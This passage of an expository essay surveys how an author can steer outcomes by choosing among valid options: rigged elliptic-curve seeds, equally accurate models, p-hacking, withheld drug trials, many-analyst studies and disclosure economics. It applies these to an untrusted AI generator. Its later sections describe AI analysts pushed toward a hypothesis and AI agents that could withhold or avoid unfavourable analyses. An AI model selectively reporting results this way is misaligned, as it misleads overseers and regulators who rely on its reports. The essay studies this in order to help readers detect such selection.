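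The team then did this, requiring b to start with the eight hexadecimal digits BADA55EC as a stand-in for a weakness. A random number does so with probability 1/2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. They generated roughly a million billion (2⁵⁰) curves from seeds in about two days on 41 graphics cards, and selected three to publish. All three have the prefix, match a published seed, and pass the standard security tests and the twist test. Each card could hash 170 million seeds a second, so the cluster hit the prefix about every 0.6 seconds. Nearly all the hits failed the security tests, but the team still found its published 256-bit curve within seven hours. They believe a larger but feasible computation could find a curve with a weakness that affects only one in a trillion.

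The demonstration makes Jerry's task look easier in some ways. Testing for a prefix takes almost no computing, while testing for a real weakness might be slow. The team also wrote its own seed procedure and picked a hash function that runs fast on graphics cards. Jerry could use NIST's exact procedure, but each try would take longer. These points affect how much computing he needs, but users still can't tell a seed drawn at random from one found after a billion tries, so the seed still doesn't provide what it was supposed to.

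### Constants, smallest numbers and top speed

In 1999 the cryptographer M. Scott complained about NIST's unexplained seeds and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" Brainpool, a German consortium, took its seeds from the digits of π and e instead. Cryptographers call such values nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, because an author can't tamper with the digits of π.

The author can still choose the constant and every other part of the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues listed options they thought the public would accept. They used 17 constants, such as √2 and cos(1), and almost doubled the number by allowing reciprocals. They also had slightly more than three ways to turn digits into bits, ten hash functions, nine ways to combine the constant with a counter, six input lengths, two byte orders, and eight ways to derive the curve's two coefficients. These numbers multiply to roughly 900,000,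 close to the million or so procedures the team ran.

This time they looked for the shorter string BADA55 anywhere in one coefficient, which happens by chance about once in 136,000 procedures. Several procedures produced it, and the team wrote one up as if it were an honest proposal. Every decision in the write-up sounds sensible. The team justifies using cos(1) by saying that earlier designers had already used e and sin(1), and says it picked the hash function for "maximum" security. In the team's experience, people who see a single procedure like this think of only a few of the decisions behind it and can't believe there were a million alternatives.

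The team could have fooled readers in the same way, by generating a few curves, noticing an amusing string in one of them, and claiming they had been looking for it all along. To guard against this suspicion, they published a second procedure, based on e, whose curve contains the same string.

The paper estimates from the million procedures that Jerry could exploit a one-in-a-million weakness under plausible versions of Brainpool's rules. He would succeed about 65% of the time, by the formula 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If he could also vary the prime and other features, he would have over a billion procedures.

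A rule like Brainpool's also helps only if somebody checks that the author followed it. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it didn't produce the published curves for any size below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document gave a slightly different procedure that did produce them. Bernstein's team found no earlier public mention of the mismatch, which suggests that few people had tried to reproduce the curves.

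In 2014, Microsoft researchers proposed a stricter approach that dropped the hash and took the smallest coefficient that gave a secure curve. They claimed that this left no opportunities for manipulation. But "smallest" depends on other decisions, and Bernstein and colleagues counted the options Jerry could defend for each: 4 security levels, 8 sizes of prime, 8 shapes of prime, 2 remainders when the prime is divided by 4, 2 meanings of "first", 24 combinations of curve shape and related requirements, 3 versions of the twist test, 2 orders of search and 2 rules on the number of points. These multiply to 294,912 combinations, or about 18 bits of choice. They conclude that Jerry could target a weakness found in one curve in 100,000, and the same formula gives him a 95% chance of success.

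This estimate is weaker than the one for Brainpool because the team counted arguments without computing all the resulting curves, and some of the arguments are half joking. Users might also insist on a particular security level and prime size, which would leave 9,216 options, or about 13 bits.

The rule that is hardest for Jerry to exploit demands the fastest curve that meets the security requirements, because other people can measure speed. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 80 primes could compete, with 12 defensible sets of security criteria for each, so Jerry has fewer than 960 curves to choose from. One reason for caution is that Bernstein designed Curve25519, the paper's main example of a fast curve, so the rule that comes out best also favours his own work.

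| What users require | What the dishonest author can choose among | Rarity of weakness the author could target |
|---|---|---|
| Known security tests only | Any curve that passes | Very rare, if the author can construct weak curves |
| A curve derived from a published seed | As many seeds as the author can afford to try | One in 4 billion, shown with a harmless stand-in |
| A seed from a natural constant (Brainpool) | About a million procedures | One in a million |
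| The smallest suitable coefficient (Microsoft) | 294,912 procedures | One in a hundred thousand |
| The fastest secure curve | Fewer than 960 curves | Roughly one in a thousand |

Bernstein and colleagues show that if someone had known of a suitable weakness, acceptance rules like these would not have reliably kept it out. They also knew of no proposal that left exactly one acceptable curve. None of this is evidence that anyone sabotaged a standard. The researchers explicitly make no claim about whether such an attack has ever happened, and they don't claim to know of a secret weakness.

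### Equally accurate models, different decisions

A prediction model, like an electoral map, can meet every stated requirement and still favour some people over others. Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets a loan, and its only requirement is accuracy. It tests the model on 100 past applicants, of whom 25 have only a degree, 25 have only a house, 25 have both and 25 have neither. The applicants with exactly one of the two repaid their loans, and the rest did not.

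Suppose also that the bank uses simple points systems, which add up a score for each applicant and approve those above a threshold. The best such systems get 75 of the 100 applicants right. There are four ways to do this, each wrong about a different group of 25. For example, one system approves everyone who has a degree or a house, so it wrongly approves those with both. Another approves only those with a degree and no house, so it wrongly rejects those with a house and no degree. All four score the same on the bank's test, so whoever supplies the model decides which 25 applicants it gets wrong.

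*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), the source of this example, uses the term predictive multiplicity for problems where models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. If two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong, so the share of people for whom they differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. When every model makes many mistakes, the supplier's choice of model can therefore change the predictions for many people.

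Predicting who will commit another crime is such a problem. Marx and colleagues studied eight US datasets of people who had been arrested, charged or imprisoned. For each dataset they found the most accurate linear model they could, a points system like the bank's. For each person, they then searched for the most accurate linear model that made the opposite prediction about that person. If this second model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, they counted the person as having conflicting predictions.

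Between 4% and 53% of people had conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. One dataset covered 5,380 people whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for risk of rearrest. The best model's prediction was wrong for 33% of them, and 44% had conflicting predictions. The team also searched for the model within the one-point limit that disagreed most often with the best one. That model gave 17% of people a different prediction.

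A developer who wanted a particular prediction for one person in the dataset, such as a relative, could reverse the best model's prediction in 44% of cases and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Changing many predictions at once would require a single model that changed them all, and within the same limit it could change at most 17%. An accurate model picked at random might change far fewer.

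Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In the dataset on violent crime, 73% of African Americans had conflicting predictions, against 37% of white people. Adding a fairness requirement doesn't necessarily settle which model to choose. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and others, 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that measure too, which still leaves almost seven bits of choice.

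Later work has found that the size of the problem varies a lot. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and model design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, only two models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the choice of model changed the prediction for 1.2% of images in one group of blood-cell models and for 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound models.

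The test is also a fairly loose requirement. In one ultrasound group, measured accuracy varied by up to 16%, yet the test found no model significantly worse than the best, so a developer could have presented any of the 50 as statistically as good as the others. Larger models didn't help much unless they were more accurate.

A more reassuring result comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built replacement models from the records of about 17,500 releases and ended up with 78 of similar accuracy and similar fairness between groups. The models gave different weights to the same facts about a prisoner, but two models picked at random made the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. Most of the differing predictions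 were for people close to the line between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo suggest that extra requirements, each of which shrinks the valid set, might be part of the reason. Their models had to have similar error rates across groups, and a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation could never raise the predicted risk. But the 91% isn't comparable with the 44% from COMPAS, because the 91% is the average agreement between two models and the 44% is the share of people for whom at least one acceptable model disagrees with the best one. The 44% is better compared with the roughly 30% of people in the Catalan test who had conflicting predictions from at least two of the 78 models. Singh and Castillo didn't search for a conflicting model for each person, as Marx and colleagues had, so a developer who did could probably have changed the predictions for more than 30%.

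They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. The developer would no longer choose among the 78 models, but would still choose which models to include. The policy wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single models that the team had trained without the fairness search, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%.

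*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally accurate forecasting models can predict different paths over time, and argues that comparing them one date at a time doesn't fully capture this. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two equally accurate forecasts of patient numbers that call for different staffing plans, because one shows an early peak and the other a slow rise.

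People affected by a prediction normally see only the one from the model the developer chose. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that European law should change this. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. These duties haven't taken effect yet, and no court has ruled on that reading. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers look for other models of similar accuracy and tell the organisations using the system which individuals get conflicting predictions.

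They say that retraining the model several times with different settings or variations of the data can be enough for this search. That may be adequate for finding people whose result depends on chance, but much less so against a developer who picked the model on purpose. Marx and colleagues tried such a simple search on the COMPAS data, using 1,100 models with different settings, and found conflicting predictions for 10% of people instead of 44%. The provider would also run the search and so decide which alternatives to look for.

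## Choices among analyses in human science

Scientists usually have several defensible ways to analyse their data, and readers usually see only one. Most research on this problem concerns the p-value. This is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant. This check has a known error rate, because about one analysis in twenty passes when there is no real effect.

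### Twenty tests of nothing

Suppose a researcher tests whether any of 20 vitamins improves memory, giving each vitamin to one group of volunteers and a placebo to another. None of the vitamins works, so each test has a 95% chance of producing a p-value above 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 p-values are above 0.05 is 0.95^20, or 36%, and the chance that at least one is below 0.05 is 64%. This is the formula 1 − (1 − ε)^N again, with ε = 0.05 and N = 20. The smallest of the 20 p-values will typically be about 0.03, which would look ordinary in a journal.

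The researcher now writes a paper about vitamin B6, reporting that she gave it to 100 people and a placebo to 100 others, and that the B6 group remembered more words (p = 0.03). Every sentence is true, and anyone who reruns her code will get the same number. But a reader who knew about the other nineteen vitamins would have expected about one such result by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all twenty tests at 5%, she would have to disregard every p-value above about 0.0026.

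If a researcher tested twenty vitamins in one experiment and wrote up B6 because it came out significant, she was p-hacking. If she ran twenty separate experiments and reported only the one on B6, she withheld whole studies. If she looked at a chart of the results, noticed that the B6 group differed most from its placebo group, and tested only that difference, she ran just one test, but different data would have led her to a different one. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Her paper could be word for word the same in all three cases, and the chance of a false positive would be about 64% in each.

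### Four common liberties

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that much more common behaviour can have a similar effect to testing twenty vitamins and mentioning one. They simulated experiments that compared two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. A single fixed test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They then let an imaginary researcher take four liberties common in psychology, and counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples gave at least one significant result.

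| What the researcher does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measures two related outcomes, then tests each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Tests after 20 people per group, and adds 10 more per group if the result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Tries the analysis with and without gender | 11.7% |
| Runs three conditions, then compares any two or looks for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Takes the first two liberties together | 14.4% |
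| Takes the first three together | 30.9% |
| Takes all four | 60.7% |

By the formula for independent tests, a false-positive rate of 60.7% corresponds to about 18 tests, so four habits that each look minor give the researcher nearly as much freedom as the twenty vitamins did. Even with a stricter threshold, the problem remains large: with all four habits, 21.5% of the samples produced a p-value below 0.01, more than twenty times the expected 1%.

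Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim. In the short version of their report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040).

In the full version, the team tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They also asked the students about many other things, including political orientation, the mother's age and the square root of 100. They analysed the data after every ten or so students, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = 0.33). The short version contains no false statement, and Simmons and colleagues say it fully met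 the reporting standards of the time.

They don't blame this behaviour on dishonesty. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers measuring reaction times used very different rules for discarding slow responses. Some discarded anything over one second, and others allowed up to five. None of these rules is clearly wrong, so a researcher who wants a significant result can pick the rule that gives one and sincerely believe it was the right choice.

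The simulations show the effect of taking these liberties, but not how often scientists take them. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. In economics, the amount of p-hacking seems to depend on the method. In *Methods matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes report more of it in articles that use instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes without an experiment, than in articles based on randomized trials. One plausible reason is that a randomized trial leaves the analyst fewer decisions. They found no sign that p-hacking was less common in the most prestigious journals, or that reviewers' requests for revisions reduced it.

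### One test that could have been another

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a p-value can be misleading even when a researcher truthfully reports running only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare, and T(y; φ) the resulting test. If the analyst fixes φ before seeing the data, as in preregistration, the p-value has its usual meaning. A p-hacker computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data.

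One example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or about the military. The researcher fixes one hypothesis in advance, that context matters, but many different patterns in the data would count as support for it. An effect that appears only among men would fit because men might be more ideological, and one that appears only among women would fit because women might be more sensitive to context.

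Suppose context has no effect, and the researcher plots the results for equal numbers of men and women, then tests only the group with the larger gap. Although she runs only one test, it comes out significant whenever a test of either group would have, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%. Someone who tested both groups and hid the weaker result would have the same rate.

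Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 paper by Petersen and colleagues on men's strength and their views on redistributing wealth. The effect wasn't significant among American students when Petersen's team used the questionnaire from their Danish study. It became significant once they dropped two questions whose answers fitted poorly with the rest. They gave a sensible reason for this in their supplementary material, but if the full questionnaire had given a significant result, they might never have thought of dropping any questions.

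Some researchers reject this kind of criticism. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could sense where erotic pictures would appear on a screen before the computer placed them. He and two colleagues later defended the work by saying that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken are willing to believe this, but they reply that other outcomes would also have supported the theory. If the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, for instance, Bem could have said that arousal was interfering with their abilities.

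A p-value is how often a given procedure would produce a result like the one reported if there were no effect, so it depends on what the scientist would have done with other data. This is why scientists can fairly be criticized for analyses they would have run on data they never had. Nobody can check what a human researcher would have done, which is the main weakness of Gelman and Loken's case against any particular paper. They also say that forking paths matter much less when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise.

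### Trials that never reached the journals

Measuring how much scientists withhold requires a list of studies that doesn't depend on their results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for medicines. A company that wants approval must register its trials, state in advance how it will analyse them, and report the results of those analyses. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for each trial in the medical journals.

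The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal, three appeared as not positive, and 11 appeared in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, suggested a positive result. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen 48 out of 51 (94%) that appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

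The 11 rewritten trials are examples of selection within a study. In each, the planned main outcome wasn't significant, and the article highlighted a different result that was. Nine of the articles left out the planned outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations of patients' scores. The FDA's data gave an advantage of 0.31 across all 74 trials and 0.37 across the trials that reached journals. The journal articles gave 0.41. So missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the journals' exaggeration, and the way the articles presented the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

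The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, but selection made them look about a third more effective than they were. Readers got the same distorted picture whether companies didn't submit the negative trials or journals turned them down, and the study can't show which happened.

More recent drugs have a better record. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by the later paper's count). The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It is hard to generalize from four drugs, especially since they differed a lot from one another. For vilazodone, journals published both positive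 trials and none of the five negative ones.

### One dataset, many teams

Journals and registries show which results people picked, but not how many defensible results were available. Some researchers have studied this by giving many teams the same data and question. As Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias, and nine didn't.

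Two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 line, so this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But a football association that wanted to report that an independent team had found no significant evidence of bias could have commissioned teams like these one at a time until one did. It would have needed about three on average, and six would have given it a roughly 90% chance of getting that result.

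Breznau and colleagues (2022) ran a larger project on whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analyses the project's results from 71 teams with 158 researchers. Every team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then built its own models from the same international surveys. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues reported that "no two teams arrived at the same set of numerical results".

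The organisers of both projects reported all the teams' results, so nobody chose which conclusion the public would see. A less open organiser could have presented any one of the results. People disagree about why they vary so widely, and what readers should do about it depends on the reason.

### Different questions and uneven work

Some of the variation is legitimate because the teams were answering slightly different questions. In the immigration project, one team might measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad, and another as net arrivals per year. Long-settled communities and sudden arrivals could easily affect public opinion differently, so both teams could be right. Similarly, immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for public health care.

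Vague questions probably explain only part of the disagreement among teams, since AI analysts still disagree when told exactly what to estimate. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data, and told every analyst which quantity to report. The results still varied widely, and for a question about television news and political views they even differed in direction. Miao and colleagues also report that a gap between agents with opposite beliefs remained when they fixed the target in advance. Human teams might behave differently from these AI analysts.

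Choosing which valid analysis to present can do harm even when the analyses legitimately answer different questions. A government that wants to restrict immigration can have valid analyses of both yearly arrivals and settled residents, and publish only the first. A reader who sees only that analysis will probably take it as an answer to the broad question about immigration.

Another explanation is that some teams did worse work. In the immigration project, four or five other participants anonymously scored each team's design without seeing its results. Borjas and Breznau report that, on a standardized scale, these scores averaged 0.35 for teams with moderate views on immigration, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams.

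These scores are hard to interpret because the reviewers may have favoured conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the earlier study's finding of no effect. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth. Removing poor work also doesn't produce agreement. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, an AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, and the results of those that passed still disagreed.

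Quality and bias can also be connected. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a programming task, and the researchers randomly varied whether a simple mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were about 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. So even if people make mistakes at random, the ones they miss will tend to favour what they already believed. People probably also look harder for alternatives to a valid analysis when they dislike its result, but the experiment didn't test that.

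### Did the teams' politics matter?

Before the immigration project began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. The average estimates differed only slightly between these groups, but 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams.

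Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience, statistical skill and size. This made the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams much larger, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates (p = 0.008). Most of the increase came from adjusting for discipline. They justify this by arguing that a researcher's training can influence both political views and choice of methods.

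They trace about two-thirds of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the survey's questions about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which accounts for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single decision changed the estimates much, but some combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones.

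The 2022 paper had concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau, one of whom had led that project, attribute the conflict to its statistical model, which held the teams' design decisions constant. If politics affects results through those decisions, holding them constant hides the effect.

*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) challenges Borjas and Breznau's new result. Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but say that an odd way of coding a variable effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. When they corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. They also object that Borjas and Breznau used a different outcome and different weights from the 2022 paper. With the 2022 paper's choices,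 the effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

In their reply, Borjas and Breznau say that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. They had already stated in the original paper that the study was exploratory, that the project was not designed to test for ideological bias, and that nine anti-immigration teams were too few to measure such a bias well. They had also run 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect with p below 0.10 in 88% of them. But this check could not have revealed the problem that Auspurg and Brüderl describe if all 883 versions treated the four disputed teams the same way.

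A finding that depends on four teams out of 71 is fragile, whether or not the coding was an error, but that doesn't show that the teams' politics had no effect. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* suggests that the data might show no detectable bias, the opposite of what Borjas and Breznau claimed. With only nine anti-immigration teams, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias. Bertran and colleagues note that in both the red-card and the immigration projects, teams' expectations were not strongly related to their findings. That is some evidence against bias, although teams may expect a result without wanting it.

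These projects might also understate bias in ordinary research. The teams knew that the organisers would collect everyone's results, and they had no separate publication at stake. A researcher who needs a striking finding to get a job has more reason to keep trying analyses. But nobody in the immigration project recorded which models the teams tried and dropped, so the project can't show whether any team selected its result. A team could have reported an extreme estimate because the first sensible analysis it tried produced one.

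### What carries over to an untrusted generator

The 64% chance of a false positive in the twenty vitamin tests has no counterpart for proofs. A p-value describes a procedure, so its meaning depends on what else the researcher tried or would have tried, and selecting among noisy analyses can make a false claim look well supported. The validity of a proof depends only on the proof. Someone who writes a thousand proofs and shows one is no more likely to have proved something false than someone who wrote only that one, unless the checker has a bug.

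Science is a closer precedent when the choice is between correct answers to different questions. More data and repeat studies don't remove the influence of whoever makes that choice, as with the company that studied blood pressure instead of survival. Someone choosing between the analyses of yearly arrivals and settled residents would have just as much influence with a million more survey answers.

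The other difference is motive. Simmons and colleagues assume that nearly all researchers try to be honest, and say their proposed disclosure rules would not help against deliberate deception. Gelman and Loken think few researchers deliberately search for significant results, but that an unscrupulous one could almost certainly reach p < 0.05, and perhaps p < 0.01. The human evidence therefore mostly shows what happens when people select results without much awareness of doing so, and a generator that selects on purpose should be able to go further. *Inference after coding agents* notes that the p-value loses its guarantee whether or not the selection is deliberate.

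In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, telling an AI analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, but encouraging it to look for support changed them a great deal. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The aggressive analysts also did worse work, and the auditor rejected 57% of their analyses, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. The higher rejection rate is less reassuring than it seems, because a generator that can run the audit itself will present an analysis that passes.

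A deliberate generator may also want different results than scientists do. Scientists mostly select for significant results, so an experienced reader knows to be suspicious of a p-value of 0.04. A company with a harmful drug would want its trials to miss the harm. Suppose the harm is real and a typical trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the company runs ten independent trials, there is an 89% chance that at least one will miss the harm, and the company can publish only that one. A reader checking for p-hacking would find nothing suspicious in that trial, because its p-value would be above 0.05.

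## What a reader can infer when results are withheld

A regulator who receives one trial from a drug company can't tell from that trial whether nine others exist. But the regulator can draw inferences from the company's choice to show this one. Under some conditions, those inferences force the company to show all its trials. These conditions rarely hold for an untrusted generator, mainly because nobody else knows how many results it has.

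### How silence can reveal everything

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box containing anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. He can reveal as little as he likes but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and hold him to his word.

A seller with 100 apples will say so, since silence can only lower the price. Buyers therefore know that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then gains by disclosing the number, which leaves silent sellers with at most 98, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

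*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a more general proof. A salesman has N facts about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. He can always reveal them all, so he will conceal some only if the buyer's estimate of quality is then at least as high as it would be after full disclosure. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate quality on average, so the buyer's estimates must have the same average as they would under full disclosure. Since they are also never lower than under full disclosure, they must be the same, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

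If people could always assume the worst about withheld information, a law against lying would be enough, without a law requiring disclosure. A machine check works much like a law against lying, because it guarantees that any result the generator shows is valid. So a reader who knew exactly which results the generator held could assume the worst about any it left out, and the generator would have to show them all.

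The argument also holds only if the reader can understand what the sender reveals. Grossman mentions a doctor whose research on ulcers would take years of medical training to explain to a patient. A generator with a long technical proof or a complicated design might be in the same position, and then the reader can infer much less from its silence about the details.

### When the reader doesn't know what the sender has

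Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Checking the results shown can't verify this statement, because it is about results the reader hasn't seen. He suggests that others study the case where the number of facts is uncertain and unverifiable.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addresses the closely related question of why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, the manager might have no information, and investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news.

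Now suppose that in the apple example every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, buyers pay for the number of apples they expect, and half of all sellers haven't counted and can't prove that they haven't. The silent sellers then include both those who haven't counted and those who counted and found few apples, and their boxes hold about 41 apples on average. Sellers who have counted 41 or fewer therefore do best to stay silent, while those who have counted 42 or more announce the number.

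Even a small chance that a seller hasn't counted the apples lets sellers with low counts stay silent. If 10% of sellers haven't counted, those who have counted 23 apples or fewer stay silent. If only 1% haven't, those who have counted eight or fewer still stay silent, and they hold about the worst 9% of boxes. Honest sellers who haven't counted lose money, because buyers pay them for fewer than the 50 apples their boxes hold on average. The hidden results are the worst ones, which in a safety analysis are those the regulator most needs to see.

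An AI agent that reports one regression might have run one or a hundred, so its reader, like Dye's investors, can't tell whether it is withholding results. The agent can also choose not to run an analysis, so that it has no result to withhold. Similarly, a company that never tests whether its drug damages the liver can truthfully say that it has no results on liver damage.

Disclosure laws can help readers a little. Dye (2022) models rules against half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Managers in the model disclose more kinds of information when half-truths are defined broadly than when they are defined narrowly. If managers also have a duty to update old statements, they disclose the same information at first but more over time. To enforce either rule, though, a court would have to find out what the manager knew.

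A guarantee can sometimes replace disclosure. Grossman also considers products, such as cars, whose quality is hard to check but whose breakdowns anyone can see. The seller can offer a warranty, and buyers will suspect low quality if the warranty gives less than full cover. The city in the earlier example could ask its bridge contractor to pay any maintenance costs above a fixed sum. The contractor would then gain much less by choosing a bridge that is expensive to maintain, and nobody would have to look at the other 999 designs. But Grossman's argument requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on quality, and a bridge also wears out faster if the city lets lorries use it.

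### One supporting analysis out of ten

Suppose a company claims that its product is safe. Each analysis supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The analyses are independent, and all of them pass review.

If someone picks one analysis at random and it supports the claim, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. A reader who started out 50% confident should now be 73% confident.

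Now suppose the company holds ten analyses, may show only one, and will show a supporting one if it can. It can do this unless all ten go against it, so the odds rise by a factor of

(1 − 0.2^10) / (1 − 0.7^10) = 1.03.

Seeing a supporting analysis should raise the reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 51%, because the company has a 97% chance of finding one even if the claim is false. If the company shows none, the reader's confidence should fall sharply, because that is very unlikely if the claim is true.

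| Analyses the company holds | If it shows a supporting one, multiply the odds by | If it can't, divide the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 43 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 525 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 276,000 |

The rule for choosing which analysis to show matters as much as the number of analyses. If a competitor would show an opposing analysis whenever one existed, then a supporting analysis from that competitor would mean that all ten support the claim, and it would multiply the odds by about 18,000. The same analysis, word for word, could multiply the odds by 1.03, 2.67 or 18,000, depending on how it was chosen.

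If the reader thinks the company is equally likely to have run one analysis or ten, seeing a supporting analysis multiplies the odds by 1.42. This is less than 1.85, the midpoint of the factors for one analysis (2.67) and ten (1.03), because a company with ten analyses is more likely to have a supporting one to show. Readers therefore need a way to find out how many analyses were tried, such as a registry of trials.

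The factor of 1.03 also assumes that the company can show only one analysis, for example because the reader's time is limited. If the reader knew that there were ten and was willing to read them all, unravelling would apply. A company with more than one success would show them all to avoid seeming to have only one, so the reader should take a lone supporting analysis to mean one success and nine failures, and divide the odds by about 30,000.

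Milgrom covers the case in between, where the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In our example, if a company has to choose five of its ten analyses to show, and all five are supporting, they multiply the odds by 6.6. Five supporting analyses picked at random would multiply them by 135. Asking for more results therefore helps a good deal, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection.

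If the ten analyses are so closely related that they nearly always agree, a supporting result is almost as strong evidence as it would be if the company had run only that analysis.

### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a reader often should not prefer a random result to the sender's favourite. In the paper's basic model, each result is the true effect plus random noise, and the reader sees either one random result or the highest of k results. The reader knows k and allows for it.

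Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the sender reports the highest of ten results. That result is on average 1.54σ too high, but a reader who knows this can subtract 1.54σ. The corrected result has a standard deviation of 0.59σ, which makes it nearly as precise as the average of three random results.

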